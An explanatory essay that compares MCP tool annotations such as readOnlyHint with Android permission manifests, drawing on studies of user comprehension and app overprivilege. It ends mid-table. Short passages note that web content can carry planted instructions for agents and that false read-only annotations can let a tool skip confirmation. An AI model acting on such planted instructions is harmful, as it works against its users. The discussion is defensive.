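# Mobile app permissions and browser extension manifests as precedents for agent tool metadata

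## What permission manifests and tool annotations are

A permission manifest is a file included with a piece of software that lists, among other things, the access the software requests, such as to the camera or the user's contacts. Phones and web browsers use these files to determine what third-party software may do. Tool annotations, which are newer and looser, are optional fields in which the author of a tool for AI agents describes how the tool behaves, for example that it reads data and changes nothing. In both cases a developer makes a statement about software that other people will run, but the consequences of a missing or wrong statement are very different.

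An Android app that sends text messages needs this line in its manifest, a file with the fixed name AndroidManifest.xml:

```xml
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.SEND_SMS"/>
```

The next example is a tool definition in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. The tool is a simplified version of the weather lookup in the standard's own documentation, plus one annotation:

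```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get current weather information for a location",
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true },
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "location": { "type": "string" } }
  }
}
```

If the Android developer leaves the line out, the app can still run, but Android refuses when its code tries to send a message. According to the Android Open Source Project's *App security*, the attempt typically ends in a security exception, an error returned to the app, and Android makes the check at the lowest possible level so that apps can't bypass it. The attempt also fails if the line is present but nobody has granted the permission, as Android Developers' *App manifest overview* explains.

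This line is a request, so it is hard to say what would make it false. A developer can request permission to send text messages and never use it, which creates a risk for no benefit. But a developer who wants to send messages secretly gains nothing by leaving the request out of the manifest, because the app then can't send them.

If the weather tool's developer leaves out `readOnlyHint`, the tool still works, but the program that runs the agent should assume that the tool might change things and may ask the user before calling it. If the developer instead sets `readOnlyHint` to `true` on a tool that deletes files, the tool can still delete them. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe this case in a March 2026 blog post and add that annotations "aren't enforcement". A false annotation can be worse than a missing one, because a program that skips its confirmation dialog for read-only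 tools will also skip it for this tool.

The `readOnlyHint` line is only a declared capability, meaning something the developer says the software can or will do. Sending text messages on Android is an enforced capability, meaning the platform allows it only if the app has been granted permission.

### Agents, MCP servers and tool calls

A language model by itself produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, mostly by calling tools, which are functions that search the web, query a database or edit a file. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tool developers and agent developers a common format, so neither has to write a special connector for the other. It is very widely used. The announcement of its July 28, 2026 revision reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

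An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. A host application is the program that runs the agent, connects it to MCP servers and can ask the user for approval. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host application. The editor might connect to a server that the company Sentry runs on its own machines and to a filesystem server that runs on the user's computer. The host application creates a small component, called a client, for each connection. The specification addresses many of its rules to "clients", but in practice the host application's developers have to follow them.

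A tool call goes like this:

1. The host application asks each server for its list of tools and gets back definitions like the one above.
2. It pools the definitions from all servers into one registry and makes that available to the model.
3. The user asks about the weather in New York. The model picks `get_weather` and fills in the location.
4. The host application intercepts the call. This is its chance to check a policy or ask the user.
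5. If the call goes ahead, the server carries it out and returns a result, say 72°F and partly cloudy.
6. The host application hands the result to the model, which carries on.

The host application passes the model's calls to the server, so it can block a call before sending it. After that, it receives only what the server returns and can't control what the server does, because a local server is an ordinary program on the user's machine and a remote one runs on someone else's. Restricting the server itself requires something else, such as a sandbox, which is an environment that limits which files, networks and devices a program can reach.

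Some other parts of a tool definition are easier to check than the annotations. An author can include an output schema, which formally describes the structure of the results, and the host application can check the results against it. If the schema specifies a temperature as a number and the server returns a word, the host can detect the mismatch. A wrong `readOnlyHint` produces no such mismatch in the messages between host and server.

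MCP's access control mostly limits what an agent can do with a server. The specification requires servers to implement proper access controls, and it lets a server limit its tool list to those the caller's credentials permit. Android's check on text messages instead limits what the app, the party that made the declaration, can do to the user.

### The four behavior hints

Tool annotations entered MCP in the revision of March 26, 2025, and have changed little since. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for the July 2026 revision lists no change to their fields or defaults. Apart from a display title, there are four annotations, all true-or-false values. The definitions and defaults below follow the official Python rendering of the July 2026 schema, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*. The last column gives the maintainers' examples of what a host application might do when the value is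 true.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (when false, it only adds) | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure |
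| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities | true | Scrutinize the output for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only when `readOnlyHint` is false, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything. For example, a tool that adds an event to a calendar isn't read-only, but it only adds data, so it isn't destructive. It also isn't idempotent, because calling it twice creates two events. A tool that moves an existing event to noon is idempotent, but it overwrites the old time, so a careful author would leave `destructiveHint` at true.

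Unlike the other hints, `openWorldHint` indicates whether a tool may interact with external entities. In the schema's example, a web search tool has an open world and a memory tool has a closed one. The distinction matters partly because a web page or an email can contain instructions planted by an attacker, and language models can't reliably tell those apart from the user's own. Even a read-only search tool can therefore expose an agent to an attack. The maintainers concede that "external" is vague. Depending on where the server runs, it could mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a company's network.

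"Read-only" is also easy to misread as "harmless". A tool that fetches somebody's medical records changes nothing in its environment, so its author can truthfully mark it read-only. None of the four hints covers whether the data is private. An Android permission names what an app can access, such as contacts, location or text messages, whereas the hints only classify tools by the kind of effect they have.

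A tool without annotations gets the worst-case value on every line of the table, so it is treated as a tool that may make destructive changes, have further effects each time it is called, and interact with the outside world. In practice, the maintainers report that many servers ship without annotations and that host applications vary in how strictly they apply these pessimistic defaults.

### The trust rule

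In the July 2026 revision of the specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page states that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The comment in the schema adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. It also cautions that annotations, including the title, may not describe a tool faithfully.

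In technical standards, a capitalized MUST marks a requirement and a capitalized SHOULD marks a strong recommendation. This requirement applies to the developers of host applications, but the messages between host application and server don't show whether they have met it.

The *Tools* page also gives no test for which servers count as trusted. The maintainers' post contrasts a company that runs its own servers behind a login with a person who installs a random server from the internet, and suggests that annotations could drive policy in the first case but only provide information in the second. According to the same post, most host applications instead treat a server as trusted once it is installed. The rule therefore does very little when someone installs a random server, which is the case where it would matter most.

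The defaults describe the worst case, so every setting that departs from them makes a tool look safer: it only reads, only adds, can safely run twice, or keeps to a closed domain. A dishonest author would choose these same settings. A host application that strictly follows the trust rule will treat an untrusted server's tools as if they had no annotations, and the protocol's designers have argued since the original proposal about how useful hints are under that rule.

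### Declare, show, grant, enforce

Both systems are easier to compare when divided into four steps: a developer declares what the software requests or does, the platform or host application shows some of this to a person, someone grants access, and something enforces the limit.

An Android app declares the `SEND_SMS` permission in its manifest. According to the Android Open Source Project documentation, users of Android 5.1 and earlier agreed to the riskier permissions, which Android classes as "dangerous", when they installed or updated an app. From Android 6.0 on, they agree while the app is running. Android Developers' current overview, *Permissions on Android*, distinguishes install-time permissions, which the system grants when the user installs the app, from runtime permissions, which the app has to request during use. Android may group related permissions, such as sending and receiving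 text messages, and ask about them together, so a dialog can be less specific than the declaration behind it.

The user is not always the one who grants a permission. Android grants low-risk install-time permissions automatically, and it grants some others only to apps with the right cryptographic signature. The operating system always enforces permissions, and it can control individual actions within a permission. For example, since Android 4.2 the system has notified the user when an app tries to text a short code that uses premium services and might cost extra, and the user can block that message.

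The same steps are less demanding for `readOnlyHint`. The server's developer may declare it or omit it. The specification recommends that host applications make clear which tools the model can access and display a tool's inputs before the call. It also recommends confirmation prompts and says a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call, but it prescribes no particular way of interacting with the user. It doesn't ask anyone to display the annotations, and in March 2026 the maintainers knew of no client that showed them as context in its approval prompts. A client can therefore use a hint to decide whether to prompt the user without showing the hint in the prompt.

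The user may grant the call, or the host application may do it by rule, for instance by approving every read-only tool from a trusted server. The two systems differ most in the last step, enforcement. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page makes the host application responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements. The host can block a call, but once it has sent one, it can't ensure that a tool marked "read-only" changes nothing. In the maintainers' view, anyone who needs that guarantee should get it from network controls or a sandbox.

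### Least privilege and habituation

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have no more access than its task needs. For example, Android's developer guidance says that an app for sending audio messages should request microphone access only when the user presses the button to send one. The guidance also warns that developers who include a third-party library inherit its permission requests. Overprivilege is holding or requesting more access than the software needs. A permission check alone doesn't prevent it, because the check only establishes whether the app has a permission, not whether it needs it.

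The principle of least privilege cannot be applied to tool annotations because they do not request access. A tool that can read one folder and a tool that can read the whole disk may both accurately carry `readOnlyHint: true`. Access has to be limited elsewhere, through the credentials a server receives or a sandbox around it.

Habituation is the loss of attention that comes from seeing similar prompts repeatedly. The Android Open Source Project's security page cites user interface studies in which people who saw too many prompts began to answer "OK" to any dialog. The page gives this as a reason to show permissions once, before installation, but Android later moved the riskier ones to prompts during use.

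Agents make the problem worse because the host application can ask the user to confirm every tool call, and one task may take dozens of calls. If the application follows the pessimistic defaults, it will ask about every tool without annotations, and many tools have none. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

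## Android's permission list at installation, 2008 to 2015

For its first seven years, Android asked for all of an app's permissions at installation. *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) dates Android 1.0 to September 23, 2008, and the arrangement lasted until Android 6.0 in 2015. According to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026), the installer showed the permissions that the manifest requested, and the user had to accept all of them to install the app. Users couldn't revoke a permission afterwards.

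Users could turn off GPS for the whole phone in the settings. But to block a single app from using it, they had to uninstall the app or run an unofficial modified version of Android that allowed this.

According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Overview*, written while the model was in force, Android asked for permissions at installation because a person at that point is already comparing the app with others and hasn't yet paid for it or got used to it, so it is easy to walk away. The designers also wanted people to switch freely between apps and thought that confirmations during use would slow them down. *System Permissions*, an Android guide for developers, said that Android had no way to grant permissions at run time because that "complicates the user experience to the detriment of security".

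### 134 permissions at three levels

Android 2.2, released in May 2010, defined 134 permissions at three levels, described in *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011). Normal permissions cover actions that could annoy the user but not harm them, such as changing the wallpaper. Dangerous permissions cover actions that could cost money or expose private information, such as sending text messages or reading the contact list. Signature/System permissions cover the most powerful actions, such as deleting installed packages. In practice, only preinstalled apps could hold these, and Android ignored requests for them from other apps.

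Au and colleagues counted 137 permissions in Android 2.3.3, of which third-party apps could use only 75. Among those 75, only the permissions Android classed as "dangerous" needed the user's agreement.

Even 75 permissions was a lot for the time. Windows Phone 7 had a very similar system with 15. BlackBerry had 24, which users could set one by one, and it prompted them when an app tried something they hadn't allowed. Au and colleagues rated BlackBerry's system higher than Android's for the control it gave users, but added that some apps broke if the user denied even one permission, so the choice was often all or nothing, as on Android. They rated Android high for the amount of information it gave, but questioned whether so much information helped people or just confused them.

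### One call, from the app to the system

To send a text message, an app calls `sendTextMessage`, a function in a library that Android loads into each app's own process (the running program, with its own separate memory). In the Android Open Source Project's code for Android 4.4, the function checks that the phone number and message aren't empty, looks up a system service registered as "isms", and passes the request to it. A comment above the function lists `SEND_SMS` as a required permission, but the function doesn't check whether the app has it.

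The service runs in a different process. To reach it, the library uses a stub, a stand-in that offers the same functions as the service but only forwards each call. On the other side, a function called `sendText` receives the request, and it starts like this:

```java
mPhone.getContext().enforceCallingPermission(
        "android.permission.SEND_SMS",
        "Sending SMS message");
```

This check raises the security exception if the calling app doesn't hold `SEND_SMS`. Otherwise the function goes on to send the message.

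The permission check has to run in the service because the developer controls what happens inside the app, so a check there would be no more reliable than the developer's own statement. The library runs inside the app with the app's own rights, and Java's reflection feature lets code reach the library's hidden and private parts. A developer could therefore bypass a check in the library by calling the stub directly. Felt and colleagues note that the library does repeat some permission checks, but that nobody can rely on them for this reason. The service runs in a separate virtual machine, where the app's reflection can't reach it. App code written in other languages can't avoid the service's check either, because it still has to call the service through a Java wrapper.

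Android had no central policy specifying which calls needed which permission, so its programmers had to put a correct check into each sensitive function. The `SEND_SMS` check shows how fiddly this could be. The strict version above refuses every request that doesn't come from another process. Android's own phone app shares a process with the telephony code, so it couldn't send texts, as Brown explained in *Fix permissions check in IccSmsInterfaceManager.sendText()*, a change that loosened the check. The messaging app later took over the feature for which the phone app had needed to send texts, and Hamby restored the strict version in *Change SMS security check to enforceCallingPermission()*. Ordinary apps needed the permission throughout.

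A few permissions don't involve a service like this. An app that connects to the internet or writes to the memory card uses sockets (the endpoints of network connections) and files directly, so the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, checks those permissions. Android treats each app as a separate Linux user with its own ID. When someone installs an app that has the `INTERNET` permission, Android adds the app's user to a group that may open network sockets.

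A configuration file from the Android Open Source Project pairs the permission `INTERNET` with the group `inet` and `BLUETOOTH` with `net_bt`. A later version also pairs `WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE` with `sdcard_rw`. For these permissions, the app can do the work in its own process without asking a service, because the kernel is outside that process and the app can't alter the kernel's decision.

### Who looked at the list

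These checks held an app to the permissions its user had accepted, but they couldn't establish whether accepting them had been a good idea. Google didn't review apps at the time, so users had to judge that for themselves. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested how well users did this, through an internet survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25.

In the Android Market, as Google's app store was then called, a user who pressed "Download" saw a second page listing the app's permissions. Each permission had a large category heading, a smaller label under it, and a longer explanation that appeared only if the user tapped on it. The page put some of the less risky permissions behind a "See more" option.

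The researchers recruited the survey respondents in September 2011 through advertisements inside Android apps in the US and Canada, and paid them with a free MP3. They asked respondents what they had looked at before their last download. Only 17.5% included permissions in their answer, while 71.1% had looked at some kind of review. Using a standard questionnaire, the researchers classed 42 respondents as especially protective of their privacy, and even in that group only 40.5% said they had looked at permissions.

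People tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so the laboratory study relied on observation. In October 2011 the researchers met participants from the San Francisco Bay Area in a coffee shop and introduced themselves as computer science students, without mentioning security. They asked each participant to find and install a coupon app on their own phone while describing what they were doing. After the participant passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

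The researchers left one person out of the count because that person had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten (42%) hadn't looked this time but knew the page listed them. The remaining ten (42%) didn't know the list existed, although they had all installed apps before. Two of those ten thought the page contained legal terms of use and had no interest in reading them.

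The match between the two 17% figures is only weak evidence that the true rate is close to 17%. A result of four people out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from 5% to 37%, and the survey figure depends on what people remembered and were willing to admit. But even at 37%, most people would have installed apps without looking at the permissions.

Some participants also showed signs of habituation, which asking only once per app was supposed to prevent. Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. One participant had worried about the location permission until she noticed how many of her apps requested it. People still saw many warnings because they installed many apps, and Felt and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 90% of apps came with a permission warning.

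### What people thought the permissions meant

The survey also quizzed each respondent with three questions drawn at random from a set of 11. Each question showed a permission warning and asked respondents to tick what the permission would let an app do. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, eight (2.6%) got them all right. On average, people got 21% of their answers right.

An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of the answers contained at least one correct option. The question about the `CAMERA` permission was hard even for the researchers who wrote it. The permission covers taking new pictures, and two of the options were about seeing and deleting pictures that other apps had taken. The researchers later discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without any permission, so the right answer was to tick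 all four options, which seven of 72 respondents did.

The figure of eight in 302 understates how much people understood, because many had a rough idea of what a permission was about. But a rough idea isn't much use if it includes things the app can't do or leaves out things it can. The question about `CALL_PHONE` shows how Android's wording contributed to such errors.

This permission lets an app place phone calls. Its label was "directly call phone numbers", which is reasonably clear. Above the label, in much larger type, was the category heading "Services that cost you money". Respondents could tick more than one of these answers:

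| Answer offered for `CALL_PHONE` | Correct? | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Place phone calls | Yes | 30 |
| Charge purchases to your credit card | No | 27 |
| See who you have made calls to | No | 14 |
| Send text messages | No | 11 |
| None of these | No | 16 |
| I don't know | No | 16 |

Nearly as many people thought the app could charge their credit card as thought it could make a phone call. Only 16 of the 83 people scored on this question (19.3%) ticked the right answer and nothing else. A credit card charge is a natural reading of the heading, "Services that cost you money", though not of the permission listed under it, "directly call phone numbers". The wrong answer about text messages also had some basis, because Android listed the permission to send them under the same heading.

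The longer explanation, given in the developer guide, would have cleared this up. It describes an app calling numbers without the user's intervention and warns of unexpected calls on the phone bill. But people had to tap the warning to see it, and Felt and colleagues didn't see anyone read these explanations in the laboratory.

The researchers hypothesized that the headings caused the errors, but they didn't test the same labels without headings. The hypothesis fits the answers to all but one of the quiz questions. Laboratory participants also made the same kind of mistake when the researchers asked them to read out the permissions of an app they had recently used and explain each one in their own words. They described 29% of the permissions too broadly, and the heading could explain all but three of those cases. One participant saw the permission to read contacts under the heading "Personal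 information" and concluded that the app could access his passwords. Others saw "Phone calls" above a permission to read the phone's state and identity, and thought the app could listen to their calls.

The researchers had expected people to do better with an app they knew, since it is easy to guess why a news app needs the internet. Of the participants who encountered the internet permission, 68% explained it correctly. But none of the 11 people whose app could read their contacts explained that permission correctly, and the average participant got 39% of the explanations right.

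### Could this app send text messages?

The researchers then asked each participant whether the app they had just discussed could send text messages without their knowledge. This should have been the easiest question in the study, because text messages are familiar, the permissions were on the screen, and the answer depended only on whether `SEND_SMS` was among them. Nine of the 25 participants got it right, which is no better than guessing.

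Four participants had picked an app with the `SEND_SMS` permission, and three of them said it couldn't send texts. A few minutes earlier, one of the three had asked what the permission meant and had repeated the explanation correctly. The other 21 participants had picked apps without the permission, and 11 of them thought their app could send texts anyway. Some reasoned that an app with internet access must be able to send a message. Others saw the heading "Phone calls" and assumed it included texting. One of the 11, who had a little experience as an Android developer, didn't know whether texting had its own permission.

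This last mistake is hard to avoid with any list that shows only what an app can do. To work out what an app couldn't do, a user had to know which other permissions existed, and there were more than a hundred. In these 11 cases Android would have blocked the message, so the phone's owner was protected without knowing it. The three people who made the opposite mistake were worse off, because Android would have let their apps send texts.

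### The minority who understood

More encouragingly, six of the 25 laboratory participants in the same study explained at least 70% of their app's permissions correctly, and five of those six (20% of all participants) also looked at permissions at least some of the time. None of them had any formal technical education. Knowledge was uneven in the survey as well. Eight of the 302 respondents got all three questions right, compared with the roughly three expected if every answer had had the same 21% chance of being right.

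Some people also acted on what they read. In the survey, 56.7% claimed that they had decided against an app because of its permissions. That figure is probably too high, since the question came right after the quiz and "yes" was the first option. In the laboratory, the researchers asked for details, and five of the 25 participants could give them. One had turned down a social networking app for fear that it would post their exact location.

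Most of these five were not among the five who understood permissions. Only two people (8%) paid attention to permissions, understood them and had canceled an installation because of them. Two of the others who had canceled explained permissions very badly, and one of them got none right. They may still have made good decisions, because a user can reject an app that "asked for a bunch of accesses", as one participant put it, without knowing what each access does. But a user who judges the list by its length rather than its contents will miss a harmful app that requests only one or two permissions.

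Felt and colleagues thought a small group of competent users might protect everyone else by warning them. Android's designers had hoped for the same thing, and the *Android Security Overview* describes more sophisticated users noticing an unexpected request and raising it in the app store, where everyone can see it. In the laboratory study, 22 of the 25 participants looked at reviews while choosing the coupon app, and six said they had learned about permissions from a review or news report.

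The weakness of these reviews was that Android gave users no way to see how an app used its permissions, and researchers had built the existing tools for people with more technical skill than these participants had. A reviewer could point out that a coupon app had no obvious need for the contact list, but could not easily find out whether the app actually copied the contacts. The paper leaves open how to get people to write such reviews and how readers could check them.

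Felt and colleagues also mention an independent study from about the same time, *A Conundrum of Permissions*, in which Kelley and colleagues held twenty semi-structured interviews about how Android users felt about permissions and what they understood of them. Such interviews can bring out reasoning that a multiple-choice quiz misses. But the study was purely qualitative and didn't examine attention or behavior, so it can't confirm or correct the 17% or the number of canceled installations.

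### Enforcement without informed consent

Enforcement worked, but informed consent mostly didn't, which made the enforcement less useful. Criminals were already using apps to send text messages to premium numbers for profit, and such an app would have passed every check described above if its user had accepted `SEND_SMS` without reading the list. The checks also treated an app as a single unit. Solanki and colleagues point out that the advertising and tracking code that developers build into free apps has the same permissions as the app itself. For example, a user who let a map app see their location also let its advertisers' code see it.

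Felt and colleagues recommended that users not be able to accept or refuse permissions one at a time until they understood them better, because the choice would complicate the screen without giving users any more real control. They suggested describing risks instead of resources, so that "full Internet access" might become "use your data plan". They also wanted to hide warnings about things that rarely hurt anyone and to cut the list to a length that people could remember. They doubted that a dialog at installation could ever work well, because at that point the user can't tell which feature a permission is for.

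The installation list failed to meet principles that Google's engineers later set out. In *The Android Platform Security Model*, Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019) describe a system in which an action should happen only if the user, the developer and the platform all consent to it, and they call meaningful consent from users by far the hardest part to achieve. They write that the operating system shouldn't push a difficult problem onto the user and should let people undo their decisions where possible. The installation list showed dozens of technical permissions to people who mostly couldn't interpret them, and they could undo a decision only by removing the app.

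Mayrhofer and colleagues count the runtime permissions of Android 6.0 among the biggest changes ever made to user consent on Android. Enforcement, however, stayed largely the same according to *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018), with each system service still checking whether its caller had the necessary permission.

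## Why Android apps request more permissions than they use

Android limited an app to the permissions in its manifest, but the developer wrote the manifest, and Android didn't check whether the app's code could use every permission listed. For *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to check this, ran it on 940 apps and found that about a third requested at least one permission they couldn't use.

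### How Stowaway worked

To spot unnecessary permissions, a tool needs a list of the permissions that each function in Android's programming interface (API) requires. Android's documentation gave the required permissions for only 78 functions, so the researchers had to find out the rest by experiment.

The researchers changed Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then called as many of the API's 16,732 methods as they could. Randoop, an automatic test generator that picks methods at random and reuses their results as inputs for others, ran 60% of the methods without an error. Many of the rest needed special inputs or a particular order of calls, so the researchers wrote a second generator whose tests a person could edit. Together the two generators covered 85% of the API, including nearly every method in the classes where a check had turned up. To confirm that a method needed a permission,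 the researchers tested that the call raised a security exception without the permission and worked with it. The finished map listed 1,259 methods that check permissions, sixteen times as many as the documentation listed.

Stowaway then disassembled a compiled app, listed the API methods it called and looked each one up in the map. It also checked which permissions the app needed for system databases, such as the contact list, and for protected messages between apps and the system. This gave the largest set of permissions the app could need, and Stowaway reported any permission in the manifest outside that set. For example, it would warn about an app that listed `READ_CONTACTS` but had no code for querying contacts.

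The researchers designed Stowaway to err toward treating permissions as necessary. For example, it counted code that could never run, and it assumed any app containing the text "sdcard" needed to write to the memory card. It therefore probably missed some unnecessary permissions, though the researchers didn't measure how many.

### A third of apps, usually by one permission

The researchers downloaded the apps in October 2010, mostly from the most popular free ones. They checked 40 of the 940 by hand. Stowaway had flagged 42 permissions in 18 of these apps, and three of the 42 warnings were wrong, a false-positive rate of 7%. All three errors came from gaps in the map. For example, one app embedded a web page that requested the phone's location. Three errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely (it could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%), but even at 19%, about a quarter of apps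 would be overprivileged.

Stowaway flagged 323 of the other 900 apps (35.8%). In 105 of them, it couldn't resolve every use of reflection, which lets code choose a method by name while it runs. It flagged 53% of those 105, and the researchers suspected some were false alarms. It flagged 32.7% of the remaining 795 apps, or 30.4% after a correction for false positives.

The excess was usually small. Of the overprivileged apps, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to request the right permissions but getting some wrong, since a developer who didn't care would probably have requested many more.

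An unused permission does no harm by itself. But it adds to the warnings that users learn to ignore, and an attacker who takes control of the app through a flaw gets the permission too.

All of these apps complied with Android's enforcement, which limits an app to the permissions it requests but doesn't stop it from requesting more than it needs. Likewise, if host applications began to enforce what MCP servers declare, a weather server could still request access to the whole disk and, if granted it, remain within its limits.

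### Where the extra permissions came from

Poor documentation was one cause. It left out most methods, and it didn't match the test results for six of the 78 it covered. One entry listed `ACCESS_COARSE_UPDATES`, a permission that doesn't exist, and five of the 900 apps requested it.

Trial and error also led developers to request too many permissions, because a missing permission caused an error during testing but an unnecessary one had no visible effect.

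Felt and colleagues traced many of the extra permissions to specific mistakes:

- **Similar names.** `ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE` and `ACCESS_WIFI_STATE` sound alike but belong to different classes, and developers often requested both. Of the apps that requested the Wi-Fi permission unnecessarily, 71% did need the network one.
- **Actions that another app performs.** An app can ask the phone's camera app to take a picture, and then only the camera app needs the `CAMERA` permission. Of the apps that requested `CAMERA` unnecessarily, 81% did exactly this. Similarly, 82% of those that requested `INTERNET` unnecessarily opened a web address in the browser.
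- **Neighboring methods.** One class has methods for reading system settings, which need no permission, and methods for changing them, which do. Two of the apps in the manual check only read settings but requested the permission to change them.
- **Copied code and advice.** One app requested a permission in order to receive a message about changes in the Wi-Fi connection. It didn't need the permission, but the third-highest Google result for that message said it did.
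- **Leftovers.** Some released apps still requested `ACCESS_MOCK_LOCATION`, which developers use to fake a location during testing. Another 8% of overprivileged apps requested location permissions that Android had retired in 2008.

The manifests also showed signs of carelessness. In *Curbing Android Permission Creep*, Vidas, Christin and Cranor examined the manifests of 34,000 free apps in March 2011 and found that more than 4% listed the same permission at least twice. A duplicate gives the app nothing extra, so it can only be a mistake. The researchers built a plugin for the standard Android development tool that marked unnecessary permissions as errors while the developer was still writing the app.

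Stevens, Ganz and colleagues, in *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps*, used Stowaway's results for 10,300 free apps to study why developers misuse some permissions more than others. The more apps requested a permission, the smaller the share that requested it unnecessarily. That share was about 2% for `INTERNET` (193 of 9,789 apps) and 21% for `CAMERA` (260 of 1,244). Popular permissions also drew more questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the researchers concluded that such forums gave developers adequate documentation. The Wi-Fi example is less favorable to forums, but both can be right if the answers are better for permissions that many people ask about. The high share for `CAMERA` is also consistent with developers mistakenly requesting it when another app takes the picture.

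### The incentive to ask early

Some developers may have deliberately requested permissions their apps didn't yet use. Phones could install an update automatically unless it requested more permissions than the old version. Users then had to approve the update, and would stay on the old version until they did. A developer who expected to need a permission later could avoid this by requesting it from the start.

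Adding a permission later could also anger users. Vidas and colleagues mention the outrage when Rovio added a text-message permission to its game *Angry Birds* so that players could make in-game purchases by text.

Felt and colleagues raised the update rule as a possible motive but didn't measure its effect. The rule can't have been decisive for most developers, because apps kept adding permissions in updates anyway. In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (2012), Wei, Gomez and colleagues followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years and counted 857 added permissions and 183 removed ones. Changes to Android explained fewer than 2% of these, so nearly all the growth came from developers' own choices. About two-thirds of the increases included at least one permission that Android classed as dangerous.

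An app may request more permissions because it has more features, so Wei and colleagues also ran Stowaway on every version. They found that 19.6% of apps became overprivileged, 25.2% were overprivileged throughout, and 11.6% stopped being overprivileged. The overprivileged share therefore rose from about 37% to 45%.

Part of that rise may come from the tool, Stowaway. The map that Felt and colleagues published was for Android 2.2, but Android added `NFC`, the permission for short-range wireless communication, in a later version. `NFC` was one of the permissions that most often made apps overprivileged. If Wei and colleagues used the original map, Stowaway would have flagged `NFC` even in apps that used it.

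Later studies agree that apps requested more permissions over time, regardless of what share they needed. According to *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025), Calciati and Gorla found that 49% of 14,000 apps increased their requests in later releases. *Investigating Software Developers' Challenges for Android Permissions in Stack Overflow* (2023) reports that Taylor and Martinovic followed 30,000 apps from October 2014 to September 2016 and found that many, especially free and popular apps, added dangerous permissions.

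Developers no longer have much reason to request a permission early, at least within a permission group. Once a user has granted one permission from a group, an update can add another from the same group without a prompt. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) compared successive versions of 2.2 million apps and found that 17% had added a permission this way. For about a fifth of those apps, the two versions came from different app stores, so it is possible that no user updated directly from one to the other.

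### Recent measurements

Overprivilege hasn't gone away. Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, analyzed 9,875 apps with at least 10 million downloads each and flagged 19.77% for declaring permissions that their code didn't use. When they checked 30 of the flagged apps by hand, 23 were overprivileged. If that rate holds for all the flagged apps, the figure drops to about 15%.

This doesn't show that the problem has halved since Stowaway. The apps and the tools are different, nobody has a complete map of permissions for current versions of Android, and Liao and Xing didn't estimate how many cases they missed. Their analysis also failed on nearly a third of the apps they started with, mostly because large apps took too long.

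Studies differ widely in how many unused permissions they find. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) counted 1,169 in a sample of around 90 shopping apps, or about 13 per app. Liao and Xing found 3,497 in a sample more than a hundred times as large. The difference is probably due more to the tools used than to the apps.

Liao and Xing flagged 248 apps for a permission that Android had deprecated more than a decade earlier, in version 5.0. Solanki and colleagues point out that development tools don't make developers remove outdated permissions, and that developers under pressure to ship features have little time to remove them.

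AI models also request unnecessary permissions when they write apps. Liao and Xing gave three models and the coding tool Cursor 30 short descriptions of apps to build, and found a handful of unnecessary permissions in each one's output. When they added written guidelines on handling data to the prompt, the unnecessary permissions disappeared. The models, such as GPT-5.2, are no longer the latest, but the result suggests that some overprivilege occurs because nobody asked for it to be avoided.

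### Google's warning to developers

Stowaway and its successors check whether an app's code uses a permission, not whether the app needs it. Vidas and colleagues give the example of a battery monitor that requests the phone's location. If the app calls the location functions, perhaps to collect data for advertisers, their tool counts the permission as necessary, though a user would probably disagree.

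In August 2017 Google began comparing each app with others that do the same job. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic et al., 2019) describes the system. A language model placed every app in a mathematical space based on its name, category and description, and on which other apps people clicked on after viewing it. Apps with similar functions ended up close together, and the system treated the 150 to 200 nearest to each app as its peers.

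The Play Console, the website where developers manage their apps, showed a developer a warning if fewer than 1% of the app's peers used a permission that it requested. Google raised the threshold to 3% in September 2018. The warning said that the request was unusual and that users preferred apps with fewer permissions, but the developer could ignore it. Google's *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (2020) says the warning also reminded developers that they didn't have to include every permission requested by the libraries in their apps.

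By February 2019 Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and 59% of these apps had dropped at least one permission. That sounds like a great success, but many of them would have dropped permissions anyway. Peddinti and colleagues compared them with two other groups:

| Group | Apps that removed a permission | Permissions removed per app |
|---|---|---|
| Warned apps | 59% | 2.7 |
| Apps with unusual requests but no warning | 45% | 1.7 |
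| Apps without unusual requests | 9% | 0.3 |

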